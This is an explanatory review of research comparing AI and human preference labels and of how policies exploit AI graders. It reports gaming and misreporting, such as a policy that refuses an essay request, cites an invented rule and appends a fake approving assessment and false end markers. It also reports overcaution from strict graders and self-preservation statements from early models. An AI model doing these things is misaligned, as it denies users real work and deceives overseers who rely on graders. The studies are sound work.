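GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did. The two results differ by five points, and each has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The comparison may favour human labels, because the same small group of crowdworkers supplied those labels and judged the results. The crowdworkers also judged only one version of the model trained on GPT-4's labels, so the comparison doesn't show what people would have thought of it after much longer training.

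The result also shows that less noisy labels don't guarantee a better policy. The researchers measured noise by how often a new label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 10% for the GPT-4 grader and 35% for people, yet people preferred the policy trained on human labels.

As with Lee and colleagues' summaries, the policies learned to write longer answers under both kinds of label. Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the AI pool 64%. Answers averaged 278 characters before reinforcement learning, 683 for a policy trained on human labels, and 638 for one trained on the noisy AI labels. The two policies were measured at different points in training and had different KL penalties, so the small gap between their lengths means little.

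Longer answers gave both policies more room for errors. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the original model answered only that the German people had made it. The policy trained on human labels produced a short history in which Otto von Bismarck was mayor. The policy trained on AI labels produced an answer in which Celtic tribes founded the city and the Romans renamed it "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues could not say whether training on either kind of label had made the models more accurate.

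### Feedback or a stronger teacher?

An AI grader is often a stronger model than the one it trains, so the trained model might have improved just as much by copying the grader's answers as by learning from its judgments. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

Developers at the time often trained a model to copy answers by GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 to label pairs of answers for further training. The second step raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points for most of the starting models tested. But when Sharma and colleagues skipped the feedback and trained the models to copy GPT-4's answers, every model did as well or better. Adding GPT-4's feedback after this training helped little or not at all. The same pattern appeared with Claude in place of GPT-4.

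A simulation showed how copying a teacher's answers could work better than learning from perfect feedback. It had 100 possible answers, ranked by their true reward. The teacher usually gave answers around the 80th percentile, and the student around the 40th. The student then either copied 500,000 of the teacher's answers or learned from correct labels on 500,000 pairs of its own answers. Copying led to a higher average reward because the student's own pairs contained almost no very good answers to learn from.

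In this study, only the AI that had supplied the feedback, either GPT-4 or Claude, judged the real models, and it used the same prompt for both jobs. That should have favoured the policies trained on its feedback, so their failure to win is more striking. However, work on preference leakage found that an AI judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own text, so GPT-4 may have overrated the models that copied it.

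Sharma and colleagues didn't train a policy on human labels, so their study can't show which source of labels is better. It does weaken the common inference that a large gain from AI feedback must come from the quality of the AI model's judgments. They warn against extending their result to RLHF, because people may write mediocre example answers but still recognize a good one. A model can therefore learn things from people's choices that it doesn't learn from their examples.

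Lee and colleagues started both policies from the same model, so a stronger teacher can't explain why they tied. It could explain part of the gain over the baseline, but two of their experiments suggest that feedback can help even when the grader can't write better answers than the policy. In one, PaLM 2 Extra Small, a model the same size as the policy, labeled the summaries. Its labels matched human ones only 62.7% of the time, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the summaries were swapped. Even so, people preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, or 59% after adjusting for length. In the other experiment, on helpful replies, the same model served as the starting policy and supplied the rewards, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

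### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Those experiments used graders that are now several generations old, but a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that RLAIF can match RLHF. More recent comparisons of label sources use newer models, but they are small and have mixed results.

*RLTHF* (2025) compares policies trained on GPT-4o's labels with policies trained on human labels, using Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries. On dialogue, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels had a win rate of 49.2% against the supervised starting model, so the training had not improved it. The policy trained on human labels had a win rate of 55.7%. On summaries the two were almost level, at 59.2% for GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% for human labels. A judge biased towards models trained on AI labels would have favoured the GPT-4o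 policy, so such a bias can't explain the advantage of human labels on dialogue.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), four human annotators compared 250 pairs of answers from versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 trained on either AI labels or the dataset's original labels. The AI labels came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, rather than from a model asked for its verdict. Models trained on the probe's labels did worse than those trained on the original labels under Direct Preference Optimization, but better under a related method called IPO. Because the winner depended on the training method and the sample was small, the result is weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

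The way a developer asks for a label can matter as much as who supplies it. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) checked newer AI labellers against human choices on the same three tasks that Lee and colleagues used. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored each answer separately, it agreed with people on 79% of summary pairs, 74% of helpful pairs and 82% of harmless pairs. When it compared the two answers directly, agreement fell to 73%, 68% and 60%. Human labels also depend on the method. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), ratings of two answers conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI models. A fair comparison of label sources therefore has to use the same kind of judgment from each.

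Human labels can still teach a model preferences that a prompt doesn't elicit. *LLMAdBench* tested how well models predict which placement of an advertisement people prefer. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was the weakest judge before training, but after training on human comparisons it was significantly better than leading models that had only received instructions. The test covered only grading on a narrow task, not writing, but a policy trained on the leading models' labels would presumably have learned from less accurate judgments of what readers wanted.

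Labels from different sources can also produce models with similar scores but different errors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. For three of the four models tested, 25,000 GPT labels costing $29 produced better classifiers than human labels costing $316. But the classifiers trained on AI labels were more often confident when they were wrong. Confidence was above 90% in 2–14% of errors with human labels, 11–30% with GPT labels, and 21–39% with labels from a Qwen model. A developer who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss these confident errors. If reward models behave the same way, training them on AI labels could make their mistakes harder to find without lowering their average accuracy.

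The choice of judge still affects how large an improvement looks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a trained policy with its starting model, using both people and AI models as judges. By majority vote, the AI judges preferred the trained policy 63.3% of the time and the starting model 13.3% of the time. For non-expert human judges, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. Most of the difference comes from more ties among the human judges rather than disagreement about quality. Among the cases with a winner, the trained policy won 83% with AI judges and 85% with people.

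### How human are the human labels?

Paid raters can use AI tools themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize text. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a classifier that detects AI-written text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), also looked at how to prevent this.

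Choosing between two answers takes much less effort than writing a summary, so fewer workers may bother to use an AI model for it. Veselovsky and colleagues were unsure how far their estimate applies to other tasks. But any AI use by raters makes the two conditions more alike. If 30% of the supposedly human labels came from an AI model with the same preferences as the AI grader, a true difference of five points between the policies might appear as about three and a half. A tie could mean that people and AI models make equally good labels, or partly that some of the people were submitting an AI model's choices.

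Researchers can also introduce AI judgment into human labels. While collecting labels for *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues compared each crowdworker's choices with GPT-4's. One worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the others, so the researchers stopped working with that person and removed their labels. The worker may well have been careless, but dropping people for disagreeing with GPT-4 also makes the remaining human labels more like GPT-4's.

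The name of a dataset or method does not reliably show whether its labels came from people or AI. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) calls its training set of 1.25 million prompts RLHF data, although no human annotators helped to build it. The reference answers came from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Tests of reward models raise the same difficulty, because most preference benchmarks get their labels synthetically or automatically, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models trained on labels that people and AI models curated together.

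People labelled the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are unlikely to have asked a chatbot which answer to choose. Lee and colleagues used those labels, as did *RLTHF*. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm*, however, worked in 2023 on the platform where Veselovsky and colleagues found widespread AI use. Anyone who repeats these experiments with new human labels would need to check that the raters made the choices themselves.

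## What does a model learn when it is trained hard against an AI grader?

A model trained for long enough against an AI grader can learn to get high scores without doing what the user asked. In a 2026 experiment, a small model learned to refuse harmless requests, justify each refusal with an invented rule and then praise the refusal. An AI judge rated it about as highly as much stronger models. Which fault a model learns depends on the grader's errors and on how often the model writes answers that trigger them.

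The studies comparing AI and human labels mostly tested one finished version of each policy, so they provide little evidence about what further training would have done. To find out, researchers have to keep training the policy and evaluate it with something other than the grader that supplies its reward.

### An AI gold judge

Yixin Liu, Yue Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained models hard against AI graders in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They checked the trained models with a gold judge, the grader that an experiment treats as the standard of true quality. Their gold judge was also an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The experiment had four stages.

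1. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller graders, versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores.
3. Each small grader supplied the reward for training policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen3 4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts at different points in training.

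A developer is in a similar position when trusted judgments are expensive and a cheaper model has to stand in for them.

Some of the small graders gave a score immediately. Others, the reasoning graders, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning graders learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and its scores, and then by reinforcement learning with a reward of

1 − (predicted score − gold judge's score)² / 81

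A grader that was three points off therefore still received 0.89. Liu and colleagues found that this second stage mainly taught the graders to follow the required format.

### Graders that only give a score

The policies exploited every grader that did not reason. Most of them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the grader they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. A larger grader delayed this decline and raised the peak gold score, but even the largest did not prevent the decline. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried with the largest grader.

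The small graders were probably reliable only on answers like those they had learned from, and the policies moved away from such answers as they trained. The gold judge didn't overrate the same unusual answers, so its scores fell while the reward rose. Human ratings fell similarly when Stiennon and colleagues trained too hard against a reward model.

### Graders that reason first

With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising along with the reward. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone who looked only at these scores could have concluded that reasoning graders prevent exploitation.

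Liu and colleagues also read the answers and found that the Llama policy, trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, was refusing to do the task. It wrote that platform rules forbade the request, then added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended. It followed the marker with what looked like a separate assessment, which approved the refusal and cited an invented rule against exactly what the user had asked for. In the paper's example, the user had only asked for a short essay about which habits to change to succeed. The policy used this strategy consistently across the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected.

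The gold judge's written reasoning about that essay shows that the strategy worked because the judge treated the invented rule as real. It concluded that a refusal was the correct response and leaned towards a score of 9. Its instructions told it to rate any text crafted to win a high score as very poor, but it found no such text in the answer. The researchers revised the instructions several times to target this strategy, and the judge still failed to detect it.

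No person scored the policies in this experiment, so a high gold score means only that GPT-OSS-120B rated the output highly. A person who asked for an essay would be unlikely to rate a refusal as excellent. The null model that scored well on AlpacaEval exploited a similar weakness, but researchers designed its text for that purpose, whereas this policy found its strategy through training.

### The same trick on a public benchmark

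The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark whose AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to OpenAI's o3, although it had only 8 billion parameters.

The researchers trained another Llama policy with a pairwise grader, which compares two answers instead of scoring one. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was the share of the other seven it beat. This took about six times as long as training with single scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

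The table gives both policies' scores, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning grader | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a reasoning grader that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

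The first policy's strategy was much less effective on the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. The pairwise policy did well on both sets with a different strategy. It inserted extra requirements into its answer, as though the user had asked for them, and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements, so it marked down the other answer for ignoring them. The policy also added false end-of-text markers and repeatedly praised its own work. Without the style adjustment, its scores rose to 99.2% and 97.2%.

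GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show that the strategies would fool another company's model. Reasoning graders also don't always produce a policy this deceptive. The two policies that started from Qwen models did not reach the same level, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. But when a policy did become this deceptive, the benchmark did not reveal the deception, and a developer who used it to confirm the gold judge's scores would have been reassured.

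### Why better agreement did not help

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how closely each grader agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This agreement did not predict which graders would produce policies that the gold judge rated highly.

| Grader | Agreement with the gold judge | Did its policies do well with the gold judge? |
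|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | Yes |

The gold judge had written a separate rubric for each prompt. These rubrics raised the largest grader's agreement with the gold judge slightly above that of the best reasoning grader, but policies still exploited the largest grader. Graders that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, were also exploitable, in much the same way as graders that didn't reason.

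The amount of reasoning a grader did also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter graders to imitate the gold judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per answer. Policies exploited the low-effort grader most severely. Policies trained with the medium-effort grader were better, but on average not as good as those trained with the high-effort grader.

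Errors shared by the grader and the gold judge could explain all these results, although the experiment doesn't test this directly. A grader that has learned to reason like the gold judge would wrongly reward the same arguments, so a policy that learns to exploit the grader would also learn to exploit the gold judge. Closer imitation would then remove the small grader's own errors but leave the gold judge's. Gupta and Joshi describe the outcome as moving the hacking from the training grader to the gold judge.

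### A more accurate grader that policies could exploit

Exploitation is easier to see in mathematics, because researchers know the correct answers. For *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A program first compared each answer with the reference answer. If the program rejected an answer, an AI grader checked it again, because programs often reject correct answers that use an unexpected format.

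The researchers compared a small general-purpose model with a copy that they had fine-tuned for grading. Among answers that the program had rejected, the original model accepted 49% of the correct ones, and the fine-tuned copy accepted 62%. The share of accepted answers that were correct also rose, from 68% to 73%.

The fine-tuned grader was worse for training than the one that had not been fine-tuned. After about 450 steps, its reward rose sharply, while the reward from GPT-4o, which served as the check, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. The best version of this policy, saved before the collapse, averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for training with the program alone and 57.3% for training with the program and the grader that had not been fine-tuned.

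GPT-4o is also an AI judge, but its check is more trustworthy than the gold judge's scores because it compared answers with a known solution and agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples. The benchmark results are also consistent with its check. With a second set of training problems, the policy trained with the fine-tuned grader scored 55.5%, while the policy trained with the program alone scored 58.7%.

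A more accurate grader isn't necessarily easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives its verdict without reasoning in text first. It was more accurate than the other two graders, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They suggest that a policy can steer a grader's written reasoning. But leaving out the reasoning doesn't protect a grader in every task, since graders that gave a score directly were exploitable in the Meta and Yale experiment. xVerify's task, checking an answer against a reference, is also much simpler than scoring an essay.

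*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found that a more accurate grader helped limit exploitation. It compares two training graders with a panel of stronger AI models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgments and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The paper measures exploitation as the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the panel rejected. On medical questions, this share grew from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini. It showed no such trend with GPT-OSS-120B, although that grader still credited some criteria wrongly throughout. A more accurate grader is therefore usually worth having, even though it doesn't rule out exploitation.

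### Which error will the policy find?

Huang and colleagues left a puzzle. The general-purpose grader also accepted many nonsense answers in a fixed test, yet their policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A policy can't learn to use an error that it never triggers. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = rate at which the policy produces the pattern × grader's false-positive rate for it

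The expected number of times the grader rewards a pattern in a training step is the chance that an answer contains the pattern and is rewarded for it, multiplied by the number of answers in the step. For example, a policy might write 256 answers per step and have a grader that two patterns can fool.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Grader's false-positive rate | Rewarded answers per step |
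|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.61 | 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 |
| B | 1% | 0.90 | 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3 |

B fools the grader more easily, but A earns more reward at the start, so the policy will probably exploit A first. Testing only the grader would have made B seem the greater concern.

Lyu and colleagues ran two experiments much like this one. Pattern A was a claim that careful analysis had shown the answer to be correct, and pattern B was a promise of a proof that the answer didn't give. The researchers put A into 2% of the policy's fine-tuning examples and B into 1%. The policy then produced A in about 2.1% of its answers and B in 0.4–0.6%, so the gap in exposure was wider than in the table. It exploited A first in both runs, after 60 steps in one and 50 in the other.

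### How well exposure predicted exploitation

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Before training, the researchers tested each grader on 14 types of empty answer collected from earlier work, including stray symbols, gibberish and bare claims of correctness. During training, the grader had the reference answer and supplied the only reward, while a hidden program checked which answers were correct.

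Without intervention, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for exploitation to begin within a training run. The researchers therefore inserted the patterns into the fine-tuning data, each at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They varied each pattern's rate across starting policies, so the same grader error could be common in one run and rare in another.

A pattern counted as exploited if the share of test answers that both used it and fooled the grader rose by at least five percentage points and the increase held at the next test. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only two.

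Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the number of rewarded answers expected per step, which would be around step 90 for pattern A. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time. In all six later runs, which had only two inserted patterns each, exposure again identified the first one exploited. Exploitation began earlier than the formula predicted, but within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand.

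The result agrees with the rule that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy, under which light training amplifies a feature in proportion to its covariance with the reward. For a pattern like these, the covariance is

rate of the pattern × (acceptance rate for the pattern − average acceptance rate)

If the grader accepts 21% of all answers, pattern A scores 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0080 and pattern B scores 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069, so A still comes first. Exposure is a simpler score that leaves out this average acceptance rate. Lyu and colleagues could distinguish exploited patterns from the rest slightly better with a score that included it.

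This helps explain what happened to Huang and colleagues' two graders. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both. The fine-tuned grader was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the general-purpose grader. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the general-purpose grader in one, the only run in which that grader's highest exposure was large enough.

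One serious error can be enough to make a grader exploitable. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a grader released in 2026, rejected nearly all of the 14 patterns but accepted one of them on about 85% of problems. It would have looked safe if judged by its average across the patterns.

Evidence on graders with artificial biases is consistent with this account. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies learned to exploit six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Biases that were less related to the task took longer to find, perhaps because the policy seldom triggered them by accident.

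### Why hard prompts make exploitation more likely

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, seven showed exploitation only in the run on hard problems, and none showed it only in the run on easy problems.

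The training method accounts for much of this difference. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the studies by Liu, Huang and Lyu all used, has the policy write several answers to each prompt and compares every reward with the group's average. The gap is then divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of their spread. In a group of eight answers, if the grader accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

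√[7(1 − q) / 8q]

If the grader accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. When the grader wrongly accepts an empty answer to a hard problem, that answer may be the only one in its group to earn any reward, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, several correct answers also earn reward, so training reinforces the empty one less. Averaged over the early training steps, an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

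This is awkward for developers, who are most likely to need an AI grader on difficult tasks. But the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it can't predict everything that happens during training. Once a policy uses pattern A in most of its answers, the average acceptance rate approaches A's rate of 61%. Pattern B, with a 90% acceptance rate, then earns an above-average reward, while A no longer does. In one of the two runs with these patterns, B replaced A. In the other, the policy had stopped producing B by then, and A remained.

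Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might after discovering it, and the policy still exploited the grader in all four. In the two runs that blocked the pattern originally exploited, the policy began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the first. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the grader accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than an average answer, so using it brought little advantage.

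These results come from a single small policy, 300 steps of training and one type of mathematics problem. In the main runs, the inserted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would include by accident. The six later runs used 3–3.8%. More importantly, the researchers could calculate exposure only for patterns they already knew about. Nobody would have listed the invented-rule refusal in advance, and a larger policy could find others like it. Exposure is therefore better for ranking a grader's known errors than for showing that the grader is safe. The errors can also be subtler than stray symbols. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a policy whose grader has no reference answer can learn to write more convincing wrong answers.

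### Learning what a grader doubts

Correct answers that the grader rejects can also shape what a model learns. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or say that they didn't know. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one scored 0 and an admission of ignorance scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time.

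In one set of runs, the grader was a small Qwen model without access to the correct answers. At its normal setting, it accepted so many wrong answers that the models trained against it never learned to abstain. The researchers made it stricter, until it accepted only 35% of the answers a model gave before training.

The stricter grader rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. After training, the Llama model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, on questions that weren't in the training data. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers prevented the model from saying that it didn't know, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so the knowledge was still there.

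To check that those 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a grader's rejections for the training set of 750 questions and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. They used a more lenient setting, at which the grader accepted as many answers as a correct answer key would. The model refused to answer 5% of the questions about former capitals it knew when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

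A grader's errors on individual answers carry over to new questions much less than a consistent bias does. In one run, the grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with nothing in common. By the end of training, it rewarded 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, so the model had memorized which wrong answers were rewarded. On new questions, the grader rewarded 35–36% of the model's wrong answers, no better than chance. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

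A policy keeps exploiting a grader's error on new prompts when it can detect the situations where the error raises its reward, such as a certain topic or style of answer. Length and confident wording are easy to detect, which may partly explain why biases towards them spread so widely through a policy's answers.

The usual measurements did not reveal that the models had begun refusing to name former capitals they had known. Yue and Vance compared models trained by the strict graders with models trained by a correct answer key plus random rejections, matched so that both groups abstained equally often. Per 100 ordinary test questions, the first group refused to give 25.5 answers it had known and the second refused 26.6, but the first group's refusals were concentrated on certain topics. Replacing the single grader with a majority vote of five did not help, because the graders tended to reject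 the same answers. The five rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two models trained on their votes refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

How much a model lost depended on the grader and how strict it was. At the more lenient setting, the Llama model refused about 40% of the former capitals when trained against two of the graders, and 3% and 7% when trained against two others. No rewards in this experiment came from human raters, who might have taught the models the same thing if they had doubted the same answers.

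## Do written principles, rubrics and stated reasons make an AI grader harder to exploit?

Written criteria help a developer find and correct an AI grader's errors, but they don't stop a policy from exploiting those errors. A policy can satisfy the wording of a principle without serving its purpose, and a grader can give credit that the wording doesn't allow. The grader's explanation also doesn't reliably show why it preferred an answer.

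The case for writing criteria down is that people can read, dispute and revise them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues point out in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and summarize what they reward as a whole. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes Anthropic on the alternative, a short list of principles that people can "easily specify, inspect, and understand".

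A rater's unstated preference is harder to correct than a written rule, because someone first has to notice it. At OpenAI, some annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). Fixing such a problem often means collecting new labels, whereas a developer can change a sentence in an AI grader's instructions and run the grader again.

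That advantage applies to the text of the criteria. The policy trains on the grader's interpretation of the text, which nobody has written down.

### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues started with a model that had been trained on human feedback to be helpful but had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers.

1. The model answered a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
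2. The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random and told the model to criticize its answer by that principle.
3. The model rewrote the answer in light of the criticism. In the wifi example, the new version advised against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy.
4. The model repeated the second and third steps, with a new draw each time, until it had revised the answer four times.
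5. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model then chose between them using one of 16 principles, again drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gave the two answers became the label.

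The researchers mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning. The constitution therefore replaced human judgments only on harmlessness.

Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models found them more harmless than equally helpful models trained entirely on human labels. The finished models were also almost never evasive. The earlier models often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions, and after one objectionable message they could keep giving them for the rest of the conversation.

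A change in instructions confounded the comparison of AI labels with human ones. The instructions for the crowdworkers who produced the human labels did not discourage evasive answers. For the final test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The models trained on human labels were therefore judged by a different standard from the one they had learned. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have removed some of the gap.

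The paper describes research models from 2022, so it doesn't establish how Anthropic uses written principles in training now.

### How a policy can overdo a principle

Policies trained for too long responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers. One policy, when asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

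This is specification gaming, because the policy scored well on the stated measure without achieving what it was meant to measure. Suppose a grader compares two versions of an answer, one with a kind sentence at the end, and is asked which a friendly person would be more likely to write. It will probably choose the kinder one. The comparison doesn't account for whether this user needed reassurance, or whether the policy has already put the same sentence in many other answers.

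Each of those verdicts could be a fair application of the principle, unlike the plainly wrong verdicts of graders fooled by nonsense answers in mathematics. Checking individual labels might therefore reveal nothing to correct, and human raters who followed the same instruction could have taught the policy the same habit.

Bai and colleagues tried three remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers, drew on all 16 principles instead of using the same one for every label, and made the labels less extreme. The third remedy mattered most when the grader reasoned before choosing, because the grader then gave one answer a probability close to 100%, so the researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

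Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, while a label of 60% corresponds to about 0.4. With the limit, the policy therefore gains much less reward from pushing any one feature to an extreme.

The answers seemed to improve, but Bai and colleagues judged these remedies largely by reading samples and did not measure how often each fault remained. This supports using written criteria in one respect, since the researchers could respond to a fault by changing a sentence in the principles. But they found the fault by reading the policy's answers, and nothing in the principles would have revealed it.

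### Narrow and general principles

A more general principle might leave fewer gaps to exploit. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared specific and general principles on a problem that ordinary human feedback had not solved. Models trained to be helpful sometimes expressed a wish for power or survival. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, one model listed force and deception among its options.

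The narrow constitution had four principles for each of five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The general one had nine versions of the idea that the AI should do what is best for humanity. In the most controlled comparison, the researchers kept the prompts and pairs of answers the same and changed only the grader's principles. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and tested it on questions with one harmless answer and one risky one.

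The general principles did nearly as well as the narrow ones on some traits. They did worst on statements in which an AI insists on having its own identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait's connection to the good of humanity is less obvious.

The narrow principles had the opposite weakness. Larger reward models trained on them were better at detecting the listed traits but less accurate at judging ordinary harmfulness. The reward models trained on the general principles judged this more accurately than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found a policy trained on the general principles almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with Constitutional AI.

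The general principles worked well on the listed traits only with the largest reward model (175 billion parameters). Kundu and colleagues also acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important questions about values to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the model infers what "good for humanity" means from its training data, so it may favour the views most common there, and developers may not notice before they release the system.

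A general principle therefore replaces gaps that people can see in the text with gaps in the grader's understanding. The multiple-choice tests used fixed answers, so they don't show which kind of gap a policy would exploit sooner.

### Breaking rules into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues made the criteria much narrower, so that the grader had little to interpret. They turned OpenAI's rules for sensitive requests into simple statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgemental language. An AI grader estimated the probability that each statement was true, and these estimates went straight into the reward:

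total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the probability of one statement, and each w is that statement's weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that answers ranked higher under the written rules would get higher total rewards.

Adding the rules directly avoids a problem that can arise when a reward model has to infer them from labels. The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels refused every safe request in their test. They had to fix the data because it contained too few badly rated refusals to teach the reward model that refusing a safe request was wrong.

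The table shows the results of the final comparison, in which project researchers judged answers without knowing which model had written them. All three models had learned from human judgments of helpfulness.

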